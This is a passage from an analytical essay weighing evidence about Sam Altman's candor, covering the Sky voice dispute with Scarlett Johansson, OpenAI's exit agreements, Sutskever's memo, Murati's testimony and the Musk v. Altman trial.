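| Voice analysis | Slightly favours it | Fits | Says little about it |

The third explanation is the easiest to reject, at least for the company as a whole. On the day the voices launched, the Anchorage Daily News (2023) carried a story saying that Sky "sounds somewhat similar to Scarlett Johansson" and naming the film. In the story's next sentence, Peter Deng, then OpenAI's vice president of consumer products, said the voices were not meant to sound like any specific person. OpenAI was therefore publicly denying an intended likeness eight months before the dispute.

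But Altman and Murati may not have known what Deng knew. Murati's remark that she had to go and listen to Johansson's voice is believable if she missed one sentence in a launch story. The Journal reported that when Lourd called Altman to complain after the demonstration, Altman was incredulous and asked whether they really thought the voice sounded like Johansson. He may have been pretending. If he was sincere, he had pursued the star of *Her* for months without noticing the resemblance in his own product, and had then posted the film's title on launch day, which is possible but hard to believe.

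The soundalike explanation, by contrast, accounts for Altman's behaviour, but almost nothing from the casting supports it. Altman had a motive of sorts. According to the Journal, he said in a 2023 speech that *Her* had inspired him and other executives, which fits poorly with Murati's assurance to NPR that the way OpenAI developed the technology was "not based on the movie". The dates rule out the plainest version of this explanation, by Casey Newton of Platformer, who wrote that after Johansson declined, OpenAI went ahead "with a voice as similar to hers as it could get". The explanation could still hold if someone at OpenAI wanted a voice like hers from the start, kept that out of the brief, and got it from a shortlist that other people had drawn up. It would also mean that Altman then approached Johansson even though her agent was the person most likely to notice the imitation.

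His second approach supports this explanation less than it first seems to. Nobody could have recorded Johansson and built her voice into GPT-4o in three days, so Altman cannot have been asking her to take over the demonstration. People familiar with the exchange told the Journal that he wanted to show her what he had been working on. He would hardly have been eager to play her a voice he knew he had stolen from her, but he might have been if he knew that Sky resembled her and hoped she would be flattered or would at least give her blessing.

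That leaves the middle explanation as the most likely. It requires no hidden instruction to the casting directors, and it explains why Altman returned to Johansson just before the launch and why he posted "her". Its weak point is the word "exploited", because his post could have been about the technology. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the part of the film he had called prophetic was "the whole interaction models of how people use AI", and his blog post on GPT-4o said the new voice mode "feels like AI from the movies". But he posted "her" days after asking Johansson to reconsider, and he must at least have seen how people would take it.

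Molla offers a milder version, guessing that the likeness worried Altman. That would explain his approaches to Johansson but not his "her" post, which a worried chief executive should have avoided writing.

### Copying and candor

The casting records make it very unlikely that OpenAI used Johansson's recordings and fairly unlikely that it hired an imitator. They are weaker evidence about Altman's candor, as a claim-by-claim reading of his short statement of 20 May shows.

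Altman said that the voice was not Johansson's, and everything published since supports him. The evidence also supports his claim that OpenAI cast the actress before any outreach, even with the Journal's earlier date. His explanation for the pause, respect for Johansson, leaves out her lawyers' letters. The records cannot confirm his remaining claim, that OpenAI "never intended" the voice to resemble hers. It is probably true of the casting, but whether it is true of everything OpenAI did with Sky up to May 2024 depends on what people said inside the company.

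In *'Sky' Speaks!*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler saw the same difficulty, though he thought the documents made a good case for OpenAI. He noted that several other OpenAI employees had alluded to *Her* at the launch, and that a lawsuit could expose the company's emails and texts. He thought even a passing private remark that the voices should work as they do in the film might lose OpenAI the case. NPR reported that it was unknown whether Altman had ever privately told the people casting Sky to take Johansson as an inspiration. If he had, his denial would be false even if the flier, the dates and the actress's account were all accurate.

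## How much the episode adds to other evidence about Altman's honesty

Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether Altman privately wanted a voice like Johansson's, so people have tended to judge his denial by his record. Critics said that record showed a pattern of dishonesty, but the episodes they listed alongside Sky differ a good deal in what they could show about his honesty. Better evidence came out later from people who had worked with him.

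### The other affairs of May 2024

The departure of the superalignment team's leaders is weak evidence about Altman's honesty. Only the broken promise of computing power is relevant, and breaking a promise is dishonest only if the person who made it never meant to keep it or hid that he had stopped trying. OpenAI had given itself four years, so in May 2024 it could have replied that most of the computing power was still to come. That reply became hard to believe once OpenAI dissolved the team, and harder still after The New Yorker reported how little the team had received. The affair is a good reason not to rely on OpenAI's commitments, but it doesn't show whether Altman expected the company to keep this one when it was made.

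The exit terms bear directly on whether Altman was truthful, because he made a claim about what he knew. In a post of 18 May, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprinted, he said that the provision embarrassed him and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Four days later Vox published company papers that made this hard to accept. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, that gave the company power to take back vested equity. Gizmodo noted that other senior executives had signed papers too. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the exit agreement, and the head of personnel, Diane Yoon, had signed the notices telling people they must accept it. OpenAI said its leaders had spotted the problem in February 2024 and begun to fix it in April, but Lightcap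 signed an exit document with the old wording on 29 April.

Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to know about the provision, but not that he knew, since chief executives sign long legal documents without reading every clause. His sentence is also ambiguous. If "this" meant that staff were using the provision to press people into signing, a document from 2023 doesn't contradict him. Given the sentences before it, though, the more natural reading is that he did not know OpenAI had such a provision, when he had signed a document containing one thirteen months earlier. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", and lawyers who draft an unusual power for a company would normally mention it to the person in charge.

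It seems more likely than not that Altman knew roughly what OpenAI could do to people who left, though he may not have remembered it when he wrote the post. Some people defended him by arguing that he is too shrewd to have knowingly kept terms that would cause an outcry when they came out. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the terms forbade people to reveal them, and they had worked for years until Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign.

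Elon Musk was by then suing OpenAI, and in April 2025 twelve people who used to work there asked the court to consider their views. The researcher Todor Markov, who was among the twelve, declared in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit terms and his part in them, Fortune (April 2025) reported. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor. He could speak first-hand about what Altman told the staff, but his declaration is further evidence of what Altman knew only if he had seen something beyond the Vox documents.

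By then OpenAI had carried out most of what it promised on 22 May 2024. It told former employees in a letter that their vested units were safe and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses, though the letter did not cover future share sales. Even so, speaking out became much less risky for someone like Markov, which is one reason the evidence about Altman improved after 2024.

The Sky dispute is weaker evidence than the rest. In the dispute over exit terms, a document with Altman's name on it bears on the exact point he denied. No comparable document contradicts his statement that OpenAI never intended Sky to resemble Johansson, and the casting records partly support it.

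### The directors, Sutskever and Murati

The old board accused Altman of not being candid with it, and its members are the best witnesses to that. Helen Toner testified in 2026 that the firing had "no one single cause". She said the directors had spoken of a pattern in his honesty and candor and in his resistance to their oversight (Fortune, 2026). Tasha McCauley testified that they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them, and that his behaviour fed a toxic culture of dishonesty, according to Futurism. This evidence is first-hand where it concerns what the directors were or were not told, such as Toner's earlier statement that nobody had told them ChatGPT was about to launch.

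Both women had reason to defend a decision that failed and cost them their board seats. Toner also had a personal quarrel. She had published an article in October 2023 that praised Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever and Altman discussed asking her to leave the board. Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported asking her to leave.

Sutskever's evidence comes from a 52-page memo that he sent to the three outside directors in the autumn of 2023. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, records that he wrote the memo after he told the directors of his concerns and they asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought they should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo in a self-deleting email, and kept it from Altman because he expected that if Altman learned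 of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy then asked where his information came from. Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Mira Murati. She had also passed on a claim from Lightcap that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it. The memo had a section on Altman lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, thought of a safety review for the model GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not asked Kwon either, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He called the board's process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience.

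That is a serious weakness in the memo, but Sutskever did not withdraw it. When asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but that he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He signed the letter calling for Altman's return, but he testified that he did so to save the company from destruction, so his signature was not a retraction either.

The memo became widely known in April 2026 through Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation in The New Yorker. They wrote that memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei's notes matter because he fell out with Altman years before the board did, so he was not repeating what Murati told Sutskever. However,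 he left OpenAI in 2020 and now runs a rival company, Anthropic.

Murati's own testimony is the strongest evidence. In a video deposition that the court heard in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the company's internal safety board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, as Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (2026). Murati heard the statement herself, it was factual, and a third person could confirm or deny it. She too now runs a competing AI company. Altman may have misunderstood the lawyers, or Murati may have misunderstood him. But a false statement to the company's chief technology officer about a safety check is close to what the directors had alleged, and much closer than anything OpenAI said about the Sky voice.

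Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) and her reporting in The Atlantic add several judgments of Altman by his colleagues, some of which Fortune quoted in June 2025. Murati told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman leading the company to artificial general intelligence, and Sutskever said he should not be the one with "the finger on the button". Amodei and his sister Daniela described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". These remarks show how much confidence Altman had lost among people who knew him well. But they are conclusions about his character, and judging whether he lied requires knowing the incidents behind them.

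### The trial

Musk, who founded OpenAI with Altman and others, sued in 2024, claiming that they had betrayed its charitable purpose for their own profit. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made Altman's honesty central, although it was not the legal issue. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that Molo told the jurors that if they didn't believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win".

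Molo said in closing that five witnesses had called Altman a liar, but the count varied in the coverage. The Mendocino Voice (2026) named four witnesses whose testimony Molo had put to Altman: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. DW reported that Molo had cited seven former OpenAI officials who found Altman untrustworthy. Molo also produced a message from the 2017 negotiations in which Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Altman they had not been able to trust his judgments throughout the talks. The message carries some weight because Brockman has since been one of Altman's closest allies and was his co-defendant, but it was about Altman's judgment and motives more than his truthfulness.

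Altman's replies were guarded. He said he believed he was trustworthy. When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, he answered, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He knew business associates had called him a liar. He disagreed with the four witnesses but said he was not aware of what they had testified. He spoke of misunderstandings and a breakdown in trust when discussing his firing, and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. When Molo raised his business interests in companies that deal with OpenAI, he said he had disclosed them and had stepped aside from decisions where appropriate.

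A fair case for Altman includes more than his own answers. Most of his accusers either compete with him or helped remove him, and the most damaging memo relied on claims its author had not checked. WilmerHale read the documents and did not think his conduct required his removal. Nearly all his staff signed a letter calling for his return. Eddy told the jury that "every other important witness" and all the documents supported Altman, while nobody supported Musk. She was mainly disputing that Musk had attached conditions to his donations, and she may well have been right about that. But her argument does not rebut what Murati said about the safety review. The staff letter doesn't either, since most employees could not have known what Altman told the board.

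The jury rejected Musk's suit on 18 May, finding that he had brought his claims too late under the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jurors only had to decide when the deadline had passed, and they could do that whatever they thought of Altman's dealings with Murati or the directors. Altman could therefore win without the jurors believing him, although Molo had told them he could not. So neither this verdict nor one for Musk would have settled whether Altman lied.

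### Where Sky comes into this record

Sky plays a small part in the later evidence. Sutskever wrote his memo months before the dispute began, so he cannot have relied on it. Introducing Farrow and Marantz on *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, WNYC Studios said they saw the 2023 firing as a key to understanding Altman. Gizmodo mentioned Johansson when covering their article, but in connection with contradictory public statements rather than deceiving colleagues.

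Neither The Mendocino Voice's account of the cross-examination nor Bloomberg's report of the closing arguments mentions Sky. Molo's questions ranged widely. According to The Mendocino Voice, he asked about Altman's earlier companies and what Altman had told the Senate about his equity. He may have thought a dispute about a voice was irrelevant to a charity's money, or he may have seen that the casting records would give Altman an easy answer. He also had little need of the Sky dispute because he had sworn testimony from Murati and Sutskever.

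Hao does tell the story, but the Irish Times' *Karen Hao on AI tech bosses* (2025) described it as one skirmish among many in her 482-page book, much of which is about the workers and resources behind AI. The newspaper nevertheless opened its interview with the Johansson dispute. More than a year after the event, it was still using the dispute to introduce Altman to readers, and it exaggerated the outcome. It wrote that "the model was scrapped" and that Johansson and her lawyers had "defeated the tech behemoths", but OpenAI had only paused one of five voices, and GPT-4o stayed in service.

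### When incidents make a pattern

Several doubtful incidents can add up to a strong case only if each one counts against Altman at least a little on its own. The incidents also have to be independent, because one fact repeated by several people should count only once.

Some of the insiders' evidence fails the second test. Murati testified that Altman misled her about the lawyers and the safety review. Sutskever's memo describes what appears to be the same incident, which he heard about from her. The directors read the memo, and The New Yorker reported on it. Molo then tried to bring up the magazine's article in a cross-examination where he was already citing Murati, according to Tech Brew. A listener could easily count four or five accusations when there was one event with one witness. There is less evidence against Altman than a count of accusers would suggest, but the case still stands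 because the directors, Amodei and the Vox documents do not all depend on Murati.

A rough calculation shows how much Sky can add. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Altman habitually misleads people. Suppose also that Murati's testimony is four times as likely if he does as if he doesn't, the evidence on the exit terms twice as likely, and the conduct over Sky 1.3 times as likely. These numbers are invented, though the ranking seems right. Sky alone would raise the 50% to about 57%. The other two items alone would raise it to 89%, and adding Sky would then make it 91%. Counting Murati's story a second time because Sutskever wrote it down would raise 89% to 97%, even though the repetition adds no new facts.

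The Sky dispute adds evidence from someone outside Altman's quarrel with his former colleagues. Johansson did not work for a competitor, had not tried to remove Altman, and knew about his approaches to her firsthand. If only his former colleagues had found him misleading, one could suspect a feud. However, Murati, the most damaging witness at the trial, is also one of the main witnesses for OpenAI's account of Sky. She said that she had chosen the voice and had not discussed it with Altman, though she still worked at OpenAI when she said so. Someone who believes her about the safety review has some reason to believe her about the casting too.

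How much Sky adds also depends on the alleged pattern. Sky is a fairly good example of OpenAI reassuring the public while leaving out the awkward part, as are the exit terms, but it is not an example of Altman telling colleagues false things to get his way. Because "candor" covers both faults, it is easy to treat evidence of one as evidence of the other. Critics also had many of Altman's public statements to choose from, and anyone who collects only the worst statements of almost any chief executive will find a pattern.

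The dispute's fame makes it easier to give the episode too much weight. Most people cannot assess a dispute about who told whom that a model could skip a review, but anyone can play the demonstration and form a view within seconds. People also remember a story about a film star, a refusal and a one-word post long after they have forgotten the exit agreements. Each retelling can feel like further confirmation, although the facts have not changed since May 2024. When The New Yorker's investigation appeared, Gary Marcus wrote in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that it vindicated concerns he had raised earlier. The investigation may well have strengthened his conclusion about Altman, but it did not make the "her" post better evidence of how OpenAI cast the voice.

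Opening the case against Altman with Sky can also help him. Someone who first hears that he stole Johansson's voice, and then learns that OpenAI had hired another actress months before he approached Johansson, may decide that the other charges are just as weak. But the casting records have no bearing on what he told Murati or what he signed in April 2023.
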